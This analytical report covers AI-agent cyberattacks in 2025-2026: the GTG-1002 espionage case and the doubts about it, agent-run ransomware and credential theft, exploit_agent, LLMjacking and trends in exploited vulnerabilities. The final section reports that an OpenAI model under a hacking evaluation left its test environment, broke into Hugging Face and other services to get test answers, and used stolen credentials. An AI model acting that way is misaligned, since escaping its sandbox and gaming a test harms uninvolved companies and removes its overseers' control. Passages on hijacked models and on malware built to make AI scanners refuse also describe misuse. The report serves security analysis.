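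Anthropic has not published an error rate. Another witness at the hearing, Michael Coates, a security investor and former head of security at Twitter, cited a Stanford test on a live network that gives a rough idea. The AI agent in that test found more vulnerabilities than nine out of ten professional testers, and 82% of the ones it reported were valid. It was a different agent doing a different job, but the test shows that an agent can outperform most experts even when almost one in five of the vulnerabilities it reports is invalid.

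The harm an error does to the attackers depends on how soon they discover it. If a stolen password doesn't work, they find out at the next login and lose little time, although failed logins can alert the victim. It is harder to catch the AI mistaking a public document for a secret one, because someone who knows the subject has to read the document. Errors like this take up the time of the skilled people the AI was supposed to replace.

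*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that Claude's unreliability might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. Other possible reasons are that many of the targets probably had good defences and that Anthropic cut the campaign short. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations in the same few weeks, so we can't tell how much Claude's unreliability mattered.

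Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It was judging the models of 2025, and there have since been reports of intrusions without a human operator.

### The case against the report, and the replies

The report irritated many security researchers. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray points out that potential victims therefore could not find this out from the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

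Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. Graham later confirmed under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI labs. This helps those partners, but not a chemical manufacturer without an agreement. Keeping the attackers' prompts and code secret makes sense because other criminals could copy them, but that reason applies much less to a list of server addresses, which investigators routinely publish.

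Indicators would not have settled the argument about AI, though, because they could show that an intrusion took place but not whether Claude or a person chose each step. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators for a suspected Chinese group. But Volexity had to infer the group's use of AI from its nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. Anthropic, by contrast, could read what the attackers asked Claude to do, but outsiders could verify almost nothing.

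Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for prompts, code samples and details of failures. Without them, she wrote, outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. She also gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks.

Other critics focused on the tools. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, widely used security software, and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that existing detection methods would probably work against it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa says that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient and that she finds the 90% figure hard to believe.

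Anthropic never claimed that the methods were new, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Defenders of the report reply that the orchestration was new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks trivial but finds it frightening that the AI largely directed them. Irregular makes a similar argument, though its business depends on companies taking such attacks seriously.

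Beaumont is probably right about how to detect the tools, since monitoring that catches a familiar scanner will catch it whether a person or a model started it. AI orchestration still matters because it makes attacks faster and more numerous. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo on the campaign, describes the AI as a way to exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, at larger scale.

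Mitrokotsa's comparison with scripts is harder to assess. Anthropic describes Claude writing code for a particular weakness and judging which stolen records were valuable. A conventional script could not do that, because it follows steps that someone wrote in advance. But without examples of the code or the judgements, outsiders cannot tell how good they were.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models of its own. Anthropic does have interests in the story. It sells Claude to security teams, and its report recommends that they try AI for defence. Graham also used the case in Congress to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He argued that export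 controls had held back Chinese models, so the attackers used an American one, which allowed Anthropic to catch them.

On the other hand, much of the report is embarrassing for Anthropic. Its safeguards failed, it took up to two weeks to notice the campaign, and its model kept making things up. A company inventing a story to advertise its product would probably have left those details out, so their inclusion makes it more likely that the campaign happened broadly as Anthropic describes. It lends less support to the 80 to 90% estimate, which makes Claude look powerful and can't be checked by anyone outside the company.

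Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would expect a Chinese state group to build its own system rather than use an American one, where it was likely to get caught. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, perhaps as a message to Washington. That motive is hard to reconcile with Graham's testimony that they routed their activity through a hidden network and went to great lengths to avoid detection. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than their alternatives.

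Anthropic says it has high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Its evidence includes the technical infrastructure, similarities to earlier Chinese groups and a list of targets that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The operators also worked roughly nine to six with lunch breaks, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence on their own because anyone can imitate them. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

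### Which doubts remain

Some people doubted that attackers could get this much out of a commercial model. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, says in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that he refuses to believe attackers can make models do things nobody else can. Even in 2025 there were reasons to disagree. Murray observed that many steps in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day, and researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT.

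Later evidence has largely settled this point. Dragos, an outside company, confirmed from the logs of the Mexican water utility case that attackers had used Claude for hands-on work in a real network.

The framework has also become less of a barrier. Klein considered it the hardest part to build in 2025, but Dotterrer and colleagues write that the leading models are increasingly effective at attacking networks of several machines without such added infrastructure. A group might now be able to run a similar campaign with less engineering skill than GTG-1002 needed.

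None of this can confirm the details of the 2025 campaign. A successful attack by someone else does not show whether Claude did 90% of GTG-1002's work or 50%, who employed the operators, or what they stole. The campaign's MITRE ATT&CK entry cites Anthropic's report for every technique it lists, so it is not independent confirmation either. If the victims published their own investigations, their records could at least establish what the attackers took and whether the other teams stayed in the networks after Anthropic banned the accounts.

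## Ransomware and credential theft with AI agents in 2026

Nearly everything public about GTG-1002 comes from the company whose model the group misused. In 2026, investigators on the victims' side began to publish accounts of attacks with AI agents, and criminals seeking money carried out many of these attacks. Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated one that involved ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays. The team also heard from the attacker during the ransom negotiations.

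### A company breached in under 10 hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026, describes a human attacker directing several AI agents. The attacker got in through a company's public API, and an agent mapped the services behind it. Other agents searched for passwords and access tokens that programmers had left in the company's source code. Some of the tokens gave access to the system where the company stored its most powerful credentials. The attacker then stole keys to the company's cloud accounts by misusing its automated process for building and deploying software. Those keys gave access to AI models that the company was paying for, which the attacker used in the rest of the attack.

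The attacker tried to plant a back door in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but the company's strict controls on changes to those files stopped the attempt. The agents did set up other ways back in, through login keys, cloud accounts and several other places, so that closing one would leave the rest open.

The attack took less than 10 hours and involved more than 50 ATT&CK techniques. Unit 42 compares its impact to the work of several red teams, the specialists companies hire to attack their own systems, and says this would normally take people around two weeks. It doesn't explain how it arrived at that estimate. The agents were more than 33 times as fast if it means two calendar weeks (336 hours), but only about 8 times as fast if it means two working weeks for one person (about 80 hours). Neither comparison seems to include the time the attacker spent preparing the agents.

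The number of techniques is also hard to interpret. In Guru and colleagues' data, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and the median banned account used 16, but those counts cover what users did through one company's models. Unit 42 counted what it found across a whole attack, and its report names only six of the techniques, as examples.

### Evidence from traces and from the negotiations

During the negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used frontier models (the most capable available) and agent frameworks built for attacks. Unit 42 also found its own evidence of AI use. The attacker's system had called several AI agents at the same time and used structured text files to pass information between agents and sessions. Unit 42 also found custom scripts that it is highly confident an AI wrote, because of how their interfaces looked. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise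 Network in Under 10 Hours* also separates the attacker's claims from the researchers' findings.

The traces are good evidence that agents did much of the work, but weaker evidence of how capable the agents were or how much they decided. The attacker's claims on these points are worth little because extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. A victim who believes that a machine has searched the whole network may be more willing to pay. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses it had exploited. The audit may have been another way to apply pressure, but few human intruders would bother to write one.

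Unit 42 calls the attack "AI-assisted" in its title but says in the text that the AI breached the network autonomously. Its more precise diagram shows a human setting objectives and making the consequential decisions, while specialised agents carry them out, share results and adapt. That makes the attack AI-operated in this report's terms. Unit 42 doesn't say how many decisions the person made, so we can't compare that number with the four to six decision points that Anthropic estimated for each of GTG-1002's attacks.

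We also know much less about the damage than about the speed. The attacker stole administrator credentials and cloud keys and ran up the company's computing bill. Unit 42 gives no ransom amount and doesn't say whether the company paid.

### A credential theft campaign built in six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published six days after Unit 42's report, includes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for stealing other people's credentials.

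The attacker assembled the agents on the spot from an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours in total. The agents managed the scanning for weaknesses, fixed problems as they came up and rotated their IP addresses without human intervention. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's IP addresses.

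The criminal built a scaffold and finished using it within a working day. In 2025, Jacob Klein of Anthropic thought the scaffold was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system. This criminal had a simpler job, scanning for credentials rather than spying on 30 organisations, and brought playbooks prepared in advance. Still, the case supports the view that the scaffold is becoming less of a barrier.

This campaign also counts as AI-operated because a person chose the base and the goal, but the harvesting ran almost on its own. In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. Two months later, it reported one, run with a system it calls exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

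The attacker obtained thousands of third parties' credentials. The harm to those parties is hard to know, because criminals can use or sell a stolen password months later, and a company breached next year may never connect the breach with this six-hour attack.

### Ten campaigns and the traces they left

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a later Unit 42 study, tracked a series of agent-run intrusions, which makes it less likely that the two earlier cases were flukes. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, puts the number at more than 10 campaigns between July and September 2026. The victims included government bodies, manufacturers, logistics firms, farms and schools.

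The attacker and the agent split the work in a similar way each time. The attacker got in through a vulnerable web application, installed a web shell and handed over to the agent. The human then gave general orders, such as to go after the payment system, while the agent looked for credentials, gained higher permissions and moved from machine to machine. Guru and colleagues rarely saw the banned accounts do this kind of work inside a network.

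The study also bears on Katerina Mitrokotsa's suggestion in the previous section that ordinary scripts could do as well as GTG-1002's agents. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways of gaining higher permissions in turn, which a script could also do. But when ready-made attack programs failed on the victim's machine, the agent built its own there, which is harder to script in advance. At an American hospitality and gaming company, an agent's first route to cloud credentials was blocked, so it obtained them another way. It then surveyed 20 cloud services in eight regions and went directly to payment and financial data.

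In the study, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a human was at work and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* wrongly combines these figures, reporting 800 commands in 140 minutes, "or one every 1.4 seconds". At that rate, the agent would have run 6,000 commands. The actual average was about one every 10.5 seconds, or somewhat less if the agent repeated some commands.

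The two figures are compatible because agents work in bursts. They issue a string of commands within seconds and then pause, perhaps to wait for a slow scan, the model's next answer or a person. The 1,600% in the headline is correct for the typical gap between commands, but it is little help in estimating how much sooner an attack ends. Another campaign in the study lasted 12 days and included more than 8,000 commands, an average of about one every two minutes.

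Dekel and Fakterman could recognise the agents without any records from an AI company, because the agents were untidy. Their commands came with section headings and comments that explained far too much. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts even contained notes on the agent's reasoning. Those notes are useful to investigators, but attackers who tell their agents to leave them out will be harder to find, so the study probably over-represents careless ones. The scripts also differ from one attack to the next, which makes it harder to tell which group is behind them. (Google has published separate guidance on defending against this kind of tool in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).)

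In an earlier case, an even more careless agent accidentally exposed its own files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 learned how the campaign worked. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how the operator sent the agent a single instruction over Telegram. The agent worked out that few of its original targets were likely to be vulnerable, compared other products by how widely companies used them and how serious their flaws were, and switched to a more promising one without being told to.

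That part of the campaign was fully autonomous by this report's definition, but the operator also attacked some targets by hand. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the attacker tried more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 confirmed three successful attacks. A success rate below 1% would be very poor for a human team, but it matters less to a criminal whose agent can try the next target with little effort.

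Attackers don't need to build such agents. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes breaches carried out with Cairn, an agent framework that anyone can download. The targets look more like those of espionage than theft, so criminals are evidently not the only ones using this method.

### The Symantec agent and the Spanish breach

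The accounts above all describe attacks on real organisations, but *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent whose instructions researchers captured without seeing it attack anyone. Symantec, a security company, had set up a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that researchers can study them. The decoy imitated an AI model left open to the internet, and in the summer of 2026 an agent tried to use it as its underlying model.

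Running a model costs money, and AI companies ban customers they catch attacking people. The agent avoids both problems by finding and using other people's unprotected models, a practice called LLMjacking. Its instructions came with about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials and databases, and installing cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. The instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without a person's approval.

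Symantec's evidence shows that the agent's makers intended it to attack fully autonomously, using most of ATT&CK's tactics. It doesn't show whether the agent works, because the honeypot never ran its tools. The limit of 100,000 actions is a setting, and no one has reported the agent reaching it. In the terms MITRE ATLAS uses to grade evidence, an attacker has "realized" only the theft of AI computing power.

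There is some evidence that such tools exist outside honeypots. In June 2026, Sysdig, another security company, saw an attacker use someone else's exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. An attacker needs only one installation with a model good enough to direct an attack, though not all of them will have one.

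In the Spanish breach, by contrast, the harm appears to be real but the AI's role is uncertain. In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency announced that it had received its first notification of a breach by an AI agent. The agent had altered personal data and gained access to invoices, according to *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) both treat the agent's role as established. Townsend (2026) writes more cautiously in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that the agent "allegedly" logged in, found a flaw and accessed the data.

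Townsend's caution seems right. European companies normally have to report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it, often long before they understand it, and victims rarely know whether a person was approving an agent's steps. I therefore think an agent probably took part in this breach, but how autonomously it acted is still unknown. The altered data deserves more attention than it got. After a theft, a company can assume everything was copied, but if some records were changed, it has to find out which ones it can still trust.

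### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the year is some evidence against the expectation that AI agents will do the most damage. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's own investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

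The AI tool belonged to Binance, the victim of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

He is persuasive about what the attack required, but attackers can use AI for steps that don't require it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, now assumes that every attacker uses AI, and a fake recruiter could write messages with a chatbot and leave the victim no trace of it. Still, on the public evidence, this was at most an AI-assisted intrusion. People planned it over months, and it caused far more measurable harm than all the agent-run attacks above.

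Segal's point about the victim's AI applies beyond Binance. The ransomware attacker used the victim's AI models, and the agent in Symantec's honeypot was looking for models to use. In both cases, the attackers wanted free computing power and cover for their activity. Unit 42 notes that attackers can hide their instructions to agents among a company's normal AI traffic.

### Old techniques in less time

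| Case | Autonomy | Main tactics | Time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack | AI-operated | Initial Access, Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Persistence | Under 10 hours | Stolen credentials and cloud keys, hijacked AI models, ransom demand |
| Google's credential theft case | AI-operated | Reconnaissance, Credential Access | Under 6 hours | Thousands of stolen credentials |
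| More than 10 campaigns, July to September | AI-operated | Discovery, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Persistence | From 140 minutes of activity to 12 days | Compromised servers and cloud accounts |
| Campaign against 460 targets | Partly fully autonomous, partly manual | Reconnaissance, Initial Access | Unclear | Three confirmed break-ins, limited impact |
| Symantec's agent | Fully autonomous by design | Reconnaissance to Impact, by design | No attack observed | None observed |
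| Spanish breach | Reported as autonomous, unconfirmed | Initial Access, Collection, Impact | Unclear | Altered personal data, exposed invoices |
| Binance theft | AI-assisted at most | Initial Access, Impact | Months | About $6.3 billion |

Investigators found very little in these attacks that was technically new. Unit 42 says the ransomware attacker needed neither a new zero-day nor exceptional skill, and Symantec's researchers recognised every technique in the agent's instructions. An expert interviewed by Unit 42 expects attackers to keep using AI to improve the existing stages of an attack, and thinks entirely new kinds of attack are less likely.

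In May 2026, Google confirmed for the first time that criminals had made a working zero-day exploit with AI's help, according to SiliconANGLE. SiliconANGLE also describes malware that contains requests about biological and nuclear weapons, apparently so that an AI security scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code. Attackers have a reason to try this only because defenders now use AI. One suspected Chinese group runs downloadable models inside its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company can see its prompts. If other groups do the same, misuse data like Anthropic's will cover a shrinking share of attackers.

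The clearest gain for criminals so far is speed, which leaves defenders less time to react. A security team that takes 24 hours to notice an intruder and lock them out would stop a two-week attack 13 days before it finished, but would be 14 hours too late to stop a 10-hour attack. Hultquist expects criminals to move toward attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to.

Speed also lets attackers be more thorough. In one of the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman studied, an agent put web shells in more than 40 places on a Windows server in 26 minutes. A person could have done the same but would probably have stopped after a few. The company then has to find all of them, because any one left behind lets the attacker back in.

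Attacks were getting faster well before AI agents could run them. The average time between a break-in and the theft of data fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, according to Unit 42 figures reported by CXO Insight ME. Agents can't explain much of that drop. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports a fall from five hours to about 72 minutes, based on more than 750 incidents, and says only that AI may have contributed. Five hours doesn't match the earlier average of two days, so Unit 42 must be measuring something different, and the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

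Unit 42 has also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and went from break-in to data theft in 25 minutes. The real attacker in 2026 took up to 24 times as long. Some of the difference will come from a larger network and more aims, and some from waiting for a person to make decisions. Criminals could avoid that wait by letting the agents decide, but the agents might then expose their own files or spend hours on the wrong target.

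## Two intrusions reported to have run without a human operator

In 2026, investigators described two intrusions in which nobody seems to have made any decisions after the AI started. In one, Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent to break into websites. In the other, OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent, without being asked to by anyone at OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

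### How exploit_agent works

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported exploit_agent on 16 November 2026. The system exploits the delay between the release of a patch, or software fix, and its installation. Anyone who compares the program before and after the patch can see roughly where the flaw was, and unpatched copies still have the flaw. Attackers used this method long before AI, but an expert had to work out the flaw from the changes.

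According to Otto, exploit_agent continuously monitors widely used software. When a fix comes out, its AI agents infer the flaw, write code to exploit it and run that code automatically. They use frontier models and locally hosted models. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network from the inside, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script deleted web shells left by rival attackers.

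Attacks ran without human direction long before AI agents existed, as when the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. Such a worm uses methods its author wrote in advance, so it stops working once everyone has fixed the flaws it exploits, whereas exploit_agent can get a new method from each new patch.

People still built the system, connected it to AI models and started it, and they may have chosen the targets. The intrusions could still have been fully autonomous, because that depends only on decisions made after launch. The reports differ on how far into the victims' systems the autonomy extended. Google says that attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", which describes how they got in. Otto's article says that no human was involved at any stage. The scripts show that the attackers had prepared for the later stages, but a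 person may have run them. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes human intervention as limited, not absent. The evidence for full autonomy is therefore good up to Initial Access and unclear after that.

### The operator, the victims and the traces

Google's evidence that the operator speaks Russian is a set of Russian comments in the code. One, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter API keys (the passwords for AI services) there and not in a chat. It sounds like a chatbot addressing its user, so an AI may have written part of exploit_agent. Chatbots usually answer in the user's language, so the comment would still suggest a Russian speaker. But many people outside Russia speak Russian, and anyone can add Russian comments to mislead investigators. Google has not named a group or a state.

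Data on a server that the attackers used pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Lazzaroni is again more careful, writing that the traces suggest such targeting. Otto doesn't say how many victims there were or what the attackers took, so we know more about how the system works than about the damage it did.

The agents sacrificed stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence, much like the agents in Dekel and Fakterman's study. The evidence helps investigators, but it helps the victim only if someone sees it before the agent has finished.

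In The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, Google calls attackers' adoption of such frameworks a "paradigm shift". One system with an unknown number of victims would be weak evidence for that on its own, but Google also saw attackers use the downloadable frameworks Cairn and PentAGI against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, and a China-linked group was building its own automated framework. These cases make it more likely that the method will spread, though Otto does not report that any of them ran without a human operator.

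### The AI-developed zero-day of May 2026

Google had already reported in May that several criminal groups were planning to use a zero-day exploit, made with AI's help, against many victims at once. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says this discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

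Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that AI helped find and exploit the flaw. The exploit code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but they are weak evidence of who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting, while conventional scanning tools mostly look for other kinds of error. This makes discovery by AI plausible, but human experts also find logical errors.

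People planned this attack and used AI for part of the preparation, so it would have been at most AI-assisted. The flaw was harder to find than the ones exploit_agent looks for, because no patch had revealed it. exploit_agent automates all of an easier job, which is enough to break into organisations that are slow to install patches.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

If AI makes exploitation easier, attackers should be using more flaws. The number of known flaws, at least, has risen. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

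By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the 2026 flaws. Even if that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws will grow as the total grows. For example, if the total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400.

The share has varied from year to year, though. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's total. By mid-November 2026, the figure for that year was 1,363, which is 54% more than in all of 2025 and about 78% more per day.

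Even this may be too high. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 12% more than half of the 2025 total. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, attackers would have had to exploit new flaws at more than twice that rate from July onward. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, shows 674 for the first eight months. The 1,363 therefore probably includes flaws that the earlier count left out, though a sharp acceleration in the autumn is also possible.

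Other organisations count differently. Cisco Talos, the research unit of the network company Cisco, found that additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws had risen 37% in a year, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

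| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in the monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | About 135% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, first half) | 884 | 495 by the end of June | About 12% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, according to Cornelißen) | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | About 78% |
| Exploited flaws (Google, according to Greig) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | About 67% |

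Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of each year. Exploitation has clearly increased, but the size of the reported increase depends heavily on the source.

Attackers exploit a falling share of published flaws, but that doesn't show that software has become safer. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate this share, because more organisations can now issue the official ID numbers, which accounts for part of the growth in published flaws. Many of the new flaws may also be of little use to attackers. Talos counted 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October updates, and attackers had exploited one of them.

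The counts also don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for flaws in general. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. But the 14 include only flaws that researchers found with AI, so they would leave out any attack that used AI to exploit a flaw a person found without it.

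Google's zero-day count is more worrying. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Chance would rarely produce such a jump if zero-days were independent, but they come in clusters because one group may use several at once. A single month could also be an outlier.

### Less time between patch and attack

Defenders also appear to have less time to install patches. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen.

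Part of this fall may come from the growing number of new flaws rather than from faster attackers. VulnCheck found, according to a company announcement on Business Wire, that more than half of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 had ID numbers from earlier years. Some of those had been public for a long time, which pushes the median up. With twice as many new flaws to choose from, attackers will tend to use more recent ones, and the median will fall even if they work no faster.

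VulnCheck also reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Based on the totals above, that is a drop from about 128 flaws in an average half of 2025 to 116 in the first half of 2026. Flaws that attackers first exploited after publication rose from about 314 to 379, so all of the growth came from flaws that were already public, the kind exploit_agent uses.

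Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Greig quotes it as attributing the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws. The 22 zero-days in August do not fit this account well, unless Google learned of some of them only later.

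In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, and the flaw became public in February. Within four days, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. An organisation that installs patches once a month would have been exposed to all six groups.

AI also produces a lot of exploits that don't work. Vendors patched two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto says most of them didn't work and probably came from AI. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that such fakes are now common after high-profile flaws. When his team at VulnCheck rejects a published exploit, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit code.

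We therefore can't measure the danger by counting published exploits. Exploits that fail also make more work for defenders than for attackers. Defenders have to examine each supposed exploit to find out whether it is real, while a system like exploit_agent can run its attempts and see which one works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agent that broke into Hugging Face used some previously unknown flaws, so it did not need a patch to learn about them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an AI agent system ran "end to end". The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

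The agent got in through the part of Hugging Face's platform that processes datasets. It then gained higher permissions, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations before the break-in. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average.

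Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response over the weekend had been slower.

To contain the intrusion, staff closed the way in, removed the agent's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They brought in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. They also had AI agents analyse the attack log, which took hours instead of the usual days.

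Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines. Running a model locally also keeps the stolen credentials in the log from going to an outside AI provider. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

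Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models or software it distributes, which would have been the worst outcome because many people build products with them. It also found no bulk copying of databases and no changes to them from the machines it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a log without signs of bulk copying doesn't prove that nothing left the company, and that an agent that changed nothing may still have been able to make changes.

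### OpenAI's admission and the lawsuit

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been measuring how well they could hack with some of their safeguards switched off. During the test, the agent left its assigned environment. It inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

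OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Modal Labs, another technology company besides Hugging Face, also said that the agent had gained access, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

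Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

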